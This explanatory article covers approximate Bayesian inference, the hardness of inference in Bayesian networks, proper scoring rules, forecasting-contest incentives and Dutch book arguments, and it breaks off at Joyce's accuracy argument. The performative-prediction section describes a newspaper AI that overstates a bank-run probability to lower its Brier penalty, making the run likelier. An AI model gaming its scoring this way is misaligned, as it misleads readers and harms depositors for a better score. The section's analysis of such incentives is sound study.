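# Approximating Bayesian Inference: How Bounded Reasoners and AI Systems Can Score Their Own Beliefs

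## Degrees of belief, Bayes' rule and the cost of exact updating

Bayesian inference is a way of revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis it takes seriously, observes something, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. Many statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers treat the rule for doing this, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, as the standard for reasoning under uncertainty. For problems of realistic size, though, following the rule exactly can take more computation than any person or machine has. Approximate Bayesian inference is the attempt to get close to the exact answer with the computation available. It requires efficient methods and a way to measure how close they come. Proper scoring rules, which are penalties that compare a stated probability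 with what happened, provide much of that measurement.

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A set of credences is *coherent* if it satisfies the laws of probability. For example, the credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1. A *bounded agent* is a reasoner, human or machine, with limited time, memory and computation. *Bayesian updating* replaces an agent's earlier credences with its credences conditional on the evidence. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes learning evidence E as setting the probability of E to 1 and leaving all probabilities conditional on E unchanged.

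### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, and nothing favours either possibility. The credences before any toss, 1/2 for each hypothesis, are the *prior*. Now the coin lands heads three times in a row.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. For the fair coin that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and for the biased coin 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior:

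$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The denominator is the total probability of the evidence, summed over all the hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. The results are the *posterior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses after exact updating.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
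|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.196 |
| Biased | 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.2560 | 0.804 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.3185 | 1 |

Because the two priors are equal they cancel, and the posterior for the biased coin is just 0.512/0.637, or about 0.804.

The agent reaches the same posterior whether it updates on the three heads together or one at a time. If it updates after each toss, using each posterior as the prior for the next, its credence in the biased coin rises from 0.5 to 0.615, then 0.719, then 0.804. A tail on the fourth toss would lower it to about 0.621.

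Often the agent cares less about which coin it has than about what will happen next. The *posterior predictive* is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses with the posterior as weights. For heads on the fourth toss it is 0.804 × 0.8 + 0.196 × 0.5, or about 0.741, up from 0.65 before any tosses. An agent that picked the likelier coin and ignored the other would answer 0.8, which is too high because the coin still has about a one in five chance of being fair.

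### Why the sums do not stay small

Most reasoners have opinions about many related claims. A credence in each claim is not enough, because credences in A and in B do not determine the credence in "A and B". Without some assumption about how the claims are related, the agent needs a probability for every combination of true and false, which means 2 to the power n joint states for n yes-or-no claims. Ten claims have 1,024 joint states, and thirty have about a billion. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot with fifty claims, "an absurdly small number", which have 1,125,899,906,842,624 joint states.

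When the agent learns that a claim is true, it updates such a table by deleting every state in which the claim is false and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. With thirty claims, it must rescale about half a billion entries, and each additional claim doubles that number.

Coherence takes a lot of computation even for an agent that never learns anything. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check all 2^140, or about 1.4 × 10^42, combinations of true and false. (The encyclopedia calls these combinations pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs have only 9,730 pairs.) Arithmetic poses the same problem on a smaller scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the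 example of a £100 prize for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from facts that nearly everyone is sure of, so a coherent agent would be sure of it too, but real people are not.

Many practical problems are manageable because some claims are independent once others are known. Take three claims from the same textbook: it is warm outside, the window is open, and there are people on the street. An open window is some evidence of people on the street, because both are more common in warm weather. But once the agent knows whether it is warm, the window may carry no further information about the street. The two claims are then independent conditional on the weather, and five numbers are enough to describe the probabilities of all three claims, where a full table would need seven. The saving grows quickly with the number of claims. Fifty yes-or-no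 claims, each of which depends directly on at most three others, need at most 400 numbers.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that records such structure. Each variable is a node, with arrows running into it from the variables it directly depends on (its parents) and a table of its probabilities given its parents' values. The coin example is a very simple network, with one node for the type of coin and an arrow from it to each toss. A thousand tosses plus the type of coin have 2 to the power 1,001 joint states, yet a laptop computes the exact posterior at once because it only has to multiply a thousand likelihoods for each of two hypotheses. The difficulty of inference comes from how the variables connect, so having many of them is not enough to make it hard.

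### What the hardness results prove

Exact inference in a Bayesian network means computing a probability given some evidence, and it can take a very long time even when the network has a compact description. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the problem is NP-hard.

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. They count polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as feasible, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as infeasible. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in a grid can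 be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

The label therefore matters in practice only if P and NP are different, which nobody had proved by late November 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe they are. That month OpenAI and Anthropic proved a related mathematical statement, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he now felt a proof of the original was not far off.

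Cooper's result holds because a Bayesian network can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, illustrates the encoding with the formula "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃". Each variable becomes a fair coin flip, and each "and" or "or" becomes a node whose value is fully determined by its parents. The probability that the top node is true then equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, here one in eight. Any method that computes this probability exactly also solves satisfiability, because the formula can be satisfied only if the probability is above zero. Satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP, so exact inference is at least that hard.

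Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate inference is hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to get every conditional probability right to within any fixed error below 1/2. Kwisthout notes that their proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three parents per node. A program that answers 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 0.5, so in the worst case no fast method can guarantee a smaller fixed error than that program does.

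Even a rough estimate of a conditional probability can be enough to determine whether a formula is satisfiable. We can encode a formula with 20 variables as above and add an unrelated event with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. We then calculate the probability that the formula came out true, given that either it did or the rare event happened. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the answer is exactly 0. If at least one does, the formula's prior probability of coming out true is at least 2⁻²⁰, about a million times that of the rare event, so the answer is above 0.999. An estimate that is off by as much as 0.49 is therefore still accurate enough to distinguish the two cases.

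The hardness result depends on conditioning on evidence. Without evidence, an agent can estimate the probability of an event to within a fixed error by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. This method fails when the evidence is improbable, because nearly all of the simulated runs don't match it. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, points out that Dagum and Luby's result also covers randomized algorithms that only have to be right with high probability, under an assumption slightly different from P ≠ NP that complexity theorists also accept.

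These theorems are narrower than the word "intractable" suggests. They concern the worst case over all networks and leave open how hard a typical network is. They rule out polynomial time but don't show that running time must grow exponentially. They also depend on extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, restate the 1993 result as applying to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For networks in which no variable's probabilities vary too widely with the values of its parents, they gave a randomised method that runs in polynomial time, at least when there are few pieces of evidence. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from determinism, because near-certain links allow someone to build a logic puzzle out of probabilities.

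### Why approximation alone is not a cure

Cognitive scientists often model perception, language learning and other abilities as Bayesian inference. When critics object that the brain could not perform the necessary calculations, defenders often reply that it approximates them. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, a 2011 letter to the journal *Cognitive Science*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued that this reply is mathematically unfounded as it stands.

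Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, which is the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest probability given some observations. Finding it is NP-hard. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the highest is still NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability reaches some threshold q, for any q strictly between 0 and 1.

People who write approximate algorithms may doubt this, since their programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the model covers every possible input, while the program does well on those for which the computation was tractable all along. Good results on test cases are therefore no evidence about inputs of a different kind, which seems the most useful point in the letter for anyone judging a bounded agent. Kwisthout and colleagues accept that minds use quick, inexact procedures,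 but they deny that calling a procedure approximate explains how it can be fast.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, two leading advocates of Bayesian models of the mind, had argued that people can behave as if they had done the Bayesian calculation without doing it, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, answer that NP-hardness is a property of the task of getting from inputs to correct outputs, whatever system performs it. If no fast procedure gets the right output for every input, then no fast neural network or unconscious process does either. They add that a bird flies well in ordinary air but fails in a violent enough storm, so an account of its flight has to include the conditions under which it works. Their reply is a good objection to the claim that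 people match the Bayesian answer everywhere. It has less force against the modest claim that people come close in the situations they usually meet, which is roughly the view van Rooij and colleagues reach.

The letter's remedy is to restrict the inputs and then prove that the restricted problem is tractable. Its main example is *treewidth*, a measure of how far a network is from being a simple branching tree. Treewidth is defined on the graph made by linking any two variables that share a child and ignoring the direction of the arrows. The variables are put into overlapping groups, and the groups are arranged in a tree, so that any two linked variables share at least one group and the groups containing any one variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that keeps that group as small as possible. The coin network has treewidth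 1 however many tosses it contains.

The computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with a network's treewidth but only linearly with its size. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables with treewidth 5 needs tables with at most 64,000 entries in total, while the full joint table has 2^1000. Limiting the number of parents each variable has is not a substitute for limiting treewidth, as Dagum and Luby's three-parent networks show.

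It is now less certain that low treewidth is also necessary. In 2010, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard version of satisfiability takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*, so the proof no longer establishes necessity. The remedy relies only on low treewidth being sufficient, which it still is.

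Other restrictions help with approximation in particular. Kwisthout lists several, including a lower bound on the probability of the evidence, which keeps sampling tractable. But a restriction makes inference tractable only where it holds, and whether the beliefs of a person or an AI system form a network of low treewidth is an empirical question.

A bounded agent can compute the exact Bayesian answer in some problems but cannot even reliably approximate it in others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common answer to why the ideal still matters is that better reasoners come closer to it, so an adult who checks more of their beliefs for consistency counts as more rational than a child who checks few. That answer assumes that coming closer is an improvement, which needs an argument. Measuring how close an agent has come takes one subtraction in the coin example, where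 a forecast of 0.75 for the next toss misses the exact answer by about 0.009. In a large network, nobody may have computed the exact answer, and the hardness results rule out a fast method that always supplies even a rough approximation. Even without the exact answer, anyone can wait for the coin to land and check what probability the agent gave to that result.

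## Proper scoring rules: the log score and the Brier score

A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes a stated probability and what actually happened and returns a number. The two scores defined here are penalties, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its users with the Brier score, while its competitor Metaculus uses the log score.

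In the coin example, the exact forecast for heads on the fourth toss was 0.741. If the coin lands heads, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.259², or 0.067, and a log score of 0.300. If it lands tails, the penalties are 0.549 and 1.351.

Other formulas also give larger penalties to forecasts that turn out worse, but with many of them a forecaster can improve its expected score by stating a probability it does not believe.

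### A rule that favours exaggeration

The simplest candidate is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and reports q. It expects a penalty of 1 − q with probability 0.7 and a penalty of q with probability 0.3:

$$0.7(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.7 - 0.4q$$

This falls steadily as q rises, from 0.42 at the honest report to 0.30 at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of rain. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.51 also does best by claiming certainty, so the two reports are the same even though the second forecaster is almost evenly unsure.

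Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss a reward equal to the probability given to what happened, which for yes-or-no questions is equivalent to scoring by absolute error. They warn against it "despite its intuitive appeal". On average, absolute error is smallest at the median of a quantity, while squared error is smallest at the mean. An outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has a median of 1 and a mean of 0.7, so a forecaster scored by absolute error does best on average by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

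### What propriety requires

Write S(q, p) for the expected penalty of reporting q when the event has probability p. A scoring rule is *proper* if honesty is never worse than any other report:

$$S(p,p) \le S(q,p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

A proper rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so that every other report has a worse expected score. For example, a rule might give a penalty of 1 when the option the forecaster called more likely fails to happen, and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is then the share of wrong answers. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.3 whether it reports 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99, so the rule is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to report 0.7 rather than any other number above 0.5.

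Here p can mean either the forecaster's own credence or the correct probability given the evidence, and both meanings matter for bounded agents. Under the first, propriety means that a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting honestly. Under the second, it means that a forecaster who reports p will do at least as well, on average, as one who reports anything else. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, points out that the second meaning does not require belief in a "true" model of the world. The standard can be an ideal forecaster with the same observations and properly calibrated uncertainty.

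The idea came from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that arbitrary verification systems tempted forecasters to hedge, because the scoring was often easier to analyse than the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared penalty as a remedy. He wrote that anyone who tried to beat it by stating only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself". He also reported that the forecasters who tried it had objected at first, partly because they were disillusioned to find how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

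The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later. His paper, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good 1992), grew out of a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society. It presents a method for encouraging people to estimate probabilities accurately, with a link to information theory. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

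### Why the Brier score is proper

With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster's report appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So the Brier score is strictly proper.

In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have averaged a score of 0.21, and one who said 0.2 every time would have averaged 0.22. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the gap between the forecast of 0.2 and the observed frequency of 0.3. Brier's published figures, 0.42 and 0.44, are twice as large because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. The real forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, averaged 0.095 on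 the scale used here.

### Why the log score is proper

The expected log score of a report q is

$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Adding and subtracting the same expression with p in place of q inside the logarithms splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{entropy of } p} \;+\; \underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{Kullback–Leibler divergence from } p \text{ to } q}$$

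*Entropy* measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when p is 0.5. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the report is from p. We still have to show that this divergence is never negative.

The proof uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Reverse the sign of the divergence, which turns the fractions over, and apply the inequality to each logarithm:

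$$p\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; (q-p) + \big((1-q)-(1-p)\big) = 0$$

The divergence is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only if q = p. The same argument works for any number of outcomes.

For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the three rules give these expected penalties:

| Report | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
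| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

### The floor and the divergence

Both proofs split the expected penalty in the same way, and the split works for every proper rule:

$$S(q,p) = \underbrace{S(p,p)}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{S(q,p)-S(p,p)}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The *floor* is the expected penalty for reporting the correct probability p. It comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and no forecaster with the same evidence can expect a lower penalty. It is p(1 − p) for the Brier score and the entropy for the log score. The *divergence* is the expected extra penalty for reporting q when p is correct. It is (q − p)² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the log score.

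A divergence is like a distance, except that it can differ depending on the direction. Under the log score, reporting 0.9 when 0.7 is correct adds 0.154 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.7 when 0.9 is correct adds 0.116. The Brier divergence is 0.04 in both cases.

The floor is often much larger than the divergence. An agent that forecasts 0.75 for the fourth toss, where the exact answer is 0.741, has a Brier divergence of about 0.00008 on top of a floor of 0.192. An agent that settled on the more likely coin and forecast 0.8 has a divergence of 0.0035. A single toss therefore gives almost no evidence of which agent is closer to the Bayesian answer.

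### Every strictly proper rule comes from a curve

In 1971 Leonard Savage, building on McCarthy, gave a formula for all the proper rules. He called it "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous version. Apart from technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. With penalties, that function is the floor with its sign reversed, so the floor is shaped like a dome.

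For a fixed report q, the expected penalty is a straight line in p, because it equals p times the penalty if the event happens plus 1 − p times the penalty if it does not. Propriety requires this line to touch the floor at p = q and never go below it. When the floor is a dome, its tangent at q meets both conditions.

The construction also works in reverse, so any dome over the interval from 0 to 1 yields a strictly proper rule. The tangent to the dome at q gives the penalties for reporting q. Its height at p = 1 is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the penalty if it does not. For the dome p(1 − p), these heights are (1 − q)² and q², the Brier penalties. For the entropy curve, they are the log penalties. There are infinitely many domes and hence infinitely many strictly proper rules, so choosing among them requires a reason beyond strict propriety.

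### Where the log and Brier scores part ways

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so one confident error can weigh heavily in an average. Suppose a forecaster assigns 80% probability to its preferred answer on each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them. Its penalties total about 50 under the log score and 16 under the Brier score. If it had instead been 99.9999% sure on one of the questions it got wrong, the log total would rise by 24% and the Brier total by 2%. If it had been completely sure, the log total would be infinite, and the average would stay infinite however well it did on later questions.

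The economist Reinhard Selten criticised the log score for this and for its sensitivity to small changes in the forecast. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 100 possible labels, where one has probability 0.901 and the others have 0.001 each. A forecast that assigns probability 1 to the most likely label has an infinite expected log score, but its Brier divergence, summed over all labels, is 0.0099.

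Whether the log score's infinite penalty is a drawback depends on the use. The penalty is easier to justify for a Bayesian reasoner, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with prior probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. A scorer who wants to avoid infinities can treat reports below 0.01 as 0.01 and reports above 0.99 as 0.99. But the scoring rule is then no longer strictly proper, because reports of 0.01 and 0.0001 get the same score.

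The two rules can also rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines fail. One forecaster gave each machine a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and the other gave each a 1 in 20 chance.

| Forecast for every machine | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| 0.05 | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

The first forecaster does better under the Brier score and the second does better under the log score. The observed frequency was 0.01. The first forecast is closer in absolute terms, with an error of 0.0099 against 0.04, but it was too low by a factor of 100, while the second was too high by a factor of 5. Observing more machines with the same failure rate would not make the two scores agree. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with infinite data, although all of them give the top rank to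 a forecaster who reports the correct probabilities.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed that, technicalities aside, every proper rule for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of the losses from simple decisions. In each decision, someone takes a precaution if the forecast probability exceeds a threshold c, which depends on how bad a needless precaution is compared with a missed one. The sum covers all thresholds. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, gives the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 50%. For a reader who must tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, the log score seems the better guide. If most decisions depend on middling probabilities, the Brier score is enough and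 its averages are steadier.

With three or more outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, while the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all of them (with two outcomes, this gives twice the yes-or-no version). Suppose outcome A happens, and compare a forecast of 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C with a forecast of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The log score is 0.511 for both. The Brier score is 0.32 for the first and 0.24 for the second, because the first put more probability on a single wrong outcome.

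With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth proper rule, up to scaling and an added constant, whose penalty depends only on the probability x given to what happened. Call this penalty s(x). Under a proper rule, reporting your true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty, so moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't lower it. This means that x·s′(x), the probability times the slope of the penalty, must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, two of the probabilities can vary independently, so x·s′(x) must be a constant, and s(x) must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition only requires x·s′(x) to be the same at x and 1 − x, which is also true of the Brier score.

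Statisticians disagree about whether the property is desirable. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo's view that, in judging a scientist's conclusions, only the probability near the true value should count. They also cite atmospheric scientists who prefer rules that give credit for near misses. For text, the property is a large practical advantage. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences, too many to add up squared errors over, but the log score uses only the probability of the sequence that occurred. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason the log score is the standard training penalty for language models. They apply the Brier score to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time rather than to whole sequences.

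The log score is also the same whether we score a sequence whole or add up the scores of its steps, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In the coin example, the exact forecasts before each of the three heads were 0.65, 0.685 and 0.716. Their log scores sum to 1.144, which is also the log score of the single forecast 0.3185 for three heads in a row. The Brier score does not have this property.

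### When the forecaster wants to win

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only from a forecaster whose only aim is to minimise its expected penalty. A contest with one prize gives forecasters another aim, which is to beat the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has probability 0.8, the second believes 0.9, and the better score wins the prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has probability 0.2. If it reports a probability above 0.9 instead, its expected score gets worse, but it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks has probability 0.8.

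Andrew Landgraf did this when he won the 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the US college basketball tournament. He said afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Choosing a different scoring rule does not help. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy. With one event and the other forecasters' reports fixed, a forecaster's report can have only four effects: she wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it does not, or never wins. She could report infinitely many beliefs, so many different reports must have the same effect, and an honest report cannot always be strictly better than every other.

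Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each earns a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, and the first wins with probability one half plus half the difference between its reward and the second's. In the example, the first forecaster has, by its own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if it honestly reports 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if it reports 0.95. The drawback is that luck often determines who wins. When there are many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

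Adjusting the scores can also make a proper rule improper, even when there is no prize. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. The divisor depends on the outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery note that the result is generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. When the underlying rule is the Brier score, the benefit from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

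### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proofs above also assume that p stays fixed whatever q the forecaster chooses. Some forecasts, which machine-learning researchers call *performative*, change the probability of what they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and then decide whether to withdraw their money.

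In a simple version of their model, a forecast of 0.7 leads to a run with probability 0.7, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.3 points to the probability of a run. The only accurate report is then 0.7, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster reports 0.85 instead, the probability of a run rises to 0.745. The report is now wrong by 0.105, yet the expected score improves to 0.201. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.011, but the floor falls from 0.210 to 0.190 because a more likely run is easier to predict. A report of 0.85 has the lowest expected penalty under the Brier score, so a forecaster that minimises its penalty will overstate the probability of a run and thereby increase it.

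When a forecast affects the outcome, rewarding accuracy alone may not be enough to secure the better outcome. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank run example, publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make the true probability match the forecast. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score does not favor the one under which the bank probably survives.

For every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast does not score best, even when the forecast's influence is mild. With two outcomes and a known limit on that influence, a specially designed rule can keep the error as small as desired. But the penalty for a given misreport must then vary enormously from one probability to another, which makes such rules impractical. No rule can keep the error arbitrarily small with three or more outcomes. In 948 simulated cases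 with five outcomes, the best-scoring report under the Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about. These were toy models with randomly drawn influence, so they show that errors can be substantial but give little indication of their size in a real market or newspaper.

One solution is to change what the forecaster optimises. If it treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it adjusts its report, then repeats the process with the new probabilities, any report it settles on is accurate. Another solution is to use several forecasters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters whose predictions guide a decision. Because one's gain is the other's loss, neither forecaster benefits from steering towards an outcome that both can easily predict. Their payoffs have to depend on the difference between their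 scores, since a single prize for the better forecaster would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

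## Why Bayesian updating is the ideal, and whether coming closer to it helps

Two kinds of argument support Bayesian updating as an ideal, one about bets and one about accuracy. Philosophers developed both for agents with unlimited computation. Neither directly shows that an agent who cannot follow Bayes' rule exactly does better by coming closer to it.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each of which an agent considers fair, that together guarantee it a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple case. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 together and always pay exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets like these to argue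 that credences should be coherent.

David Lewis extended the argument to updating. In the earlier coin example, the agent's credence in heads before the first toss is 0.65, and its credence that the coin is biased, given heads, is 0.615. Suppose it plans to jump to 0.75 if it sees heads. A bookie who knows the plan can offer three bets:

1. Before the toss, the agent sells for $61.54 a ticket that pays $100 if the coin is biased. If the coin lands tails, the sale is off and the bookie gets the money back.
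2. Also before the toss, the agent buys for $8.75 a ticket that pays $13.46 if the coin lands heads.
3. If the coin does land heads, the agent buys for $75 a ticket that pays $100 if the coin is biased.

After tails, the agent has lost the $8.75 it paid for the heads ticket. After heads, it has sold a ticket for $61.54 and bought back the same thing for $75. The $13.46 from the heads ticket covers that difference, but the agent is still down the $8.75. If it had planned to move to 0.615, the bookie would have had no price difference to exploit. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a similar set of three bets with a sure loss of two cents.

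The full argument has three premises. First, a credence commits the agent to a fair price for a bet. Second, a bookie can combine fair-priced bets into a sure loss for the agent if and only if the agent plans to update in some way other than Bayes' rule. Third, a rational agent's commitments do not guarantee it a loss. The second premise is a theorem. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* proves a version that covers evidence with a prior probability of zero, where the usual formula would divide by zero.

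One objection is that losing money is a practical problem, which an agent can avoid by refusing to bet. The usual reply is that the loss is a symptom of a fault in the agent's opinions. The agent in the example prices the same ticket, in the same circumstances, at $61.54 according to its conditional credence and $75 according to its plan, and that is a fault even if nobody offers it a bet. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (Christensen, 1996) defends this kind of reading of Dutch-book arguments for coherence.

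He had earlier raised a harder problem for extending the argument to updating. A bookie can also take money from a married couple whose credences differ, yet neither spouse is irrational for disagreeing with the other. It is unclear, then, why disagreeing with one's own later self should be any worse. The best answer is that the agent in the coin example holds its plan and its conditional credence at the same time. But this limits the conclusion to plans. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) likewise concludes that an agent ought to *plan* to update by conditioning. Bounded agents often have no plan for the evidence they will meet, so the argument often doesn't apply to them.

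The theorem also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, as heads and tails do. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks door 1, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another, empty door. If the contestant learns only "not door 2" or "not door 3", conditioning on either raises the credence in door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookie can buy a ticket on door 1 from the contestant before the host opens a door and sell it back afterwards at a higher price, so the contestant is certain to lose money by conditioning. The standard repair is to condition on "the host opened door 3", which leaves the credence in door 1 at 1/3. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, argues that real learning sometimes violates the assumption, and concludes that the argument for conditioning is invalid.

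### Credences that are less accurate than they need be

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence that involves no money. In its current form it runs:

1. The only thing that makes credences better or worse, as credences, is their accuracy.
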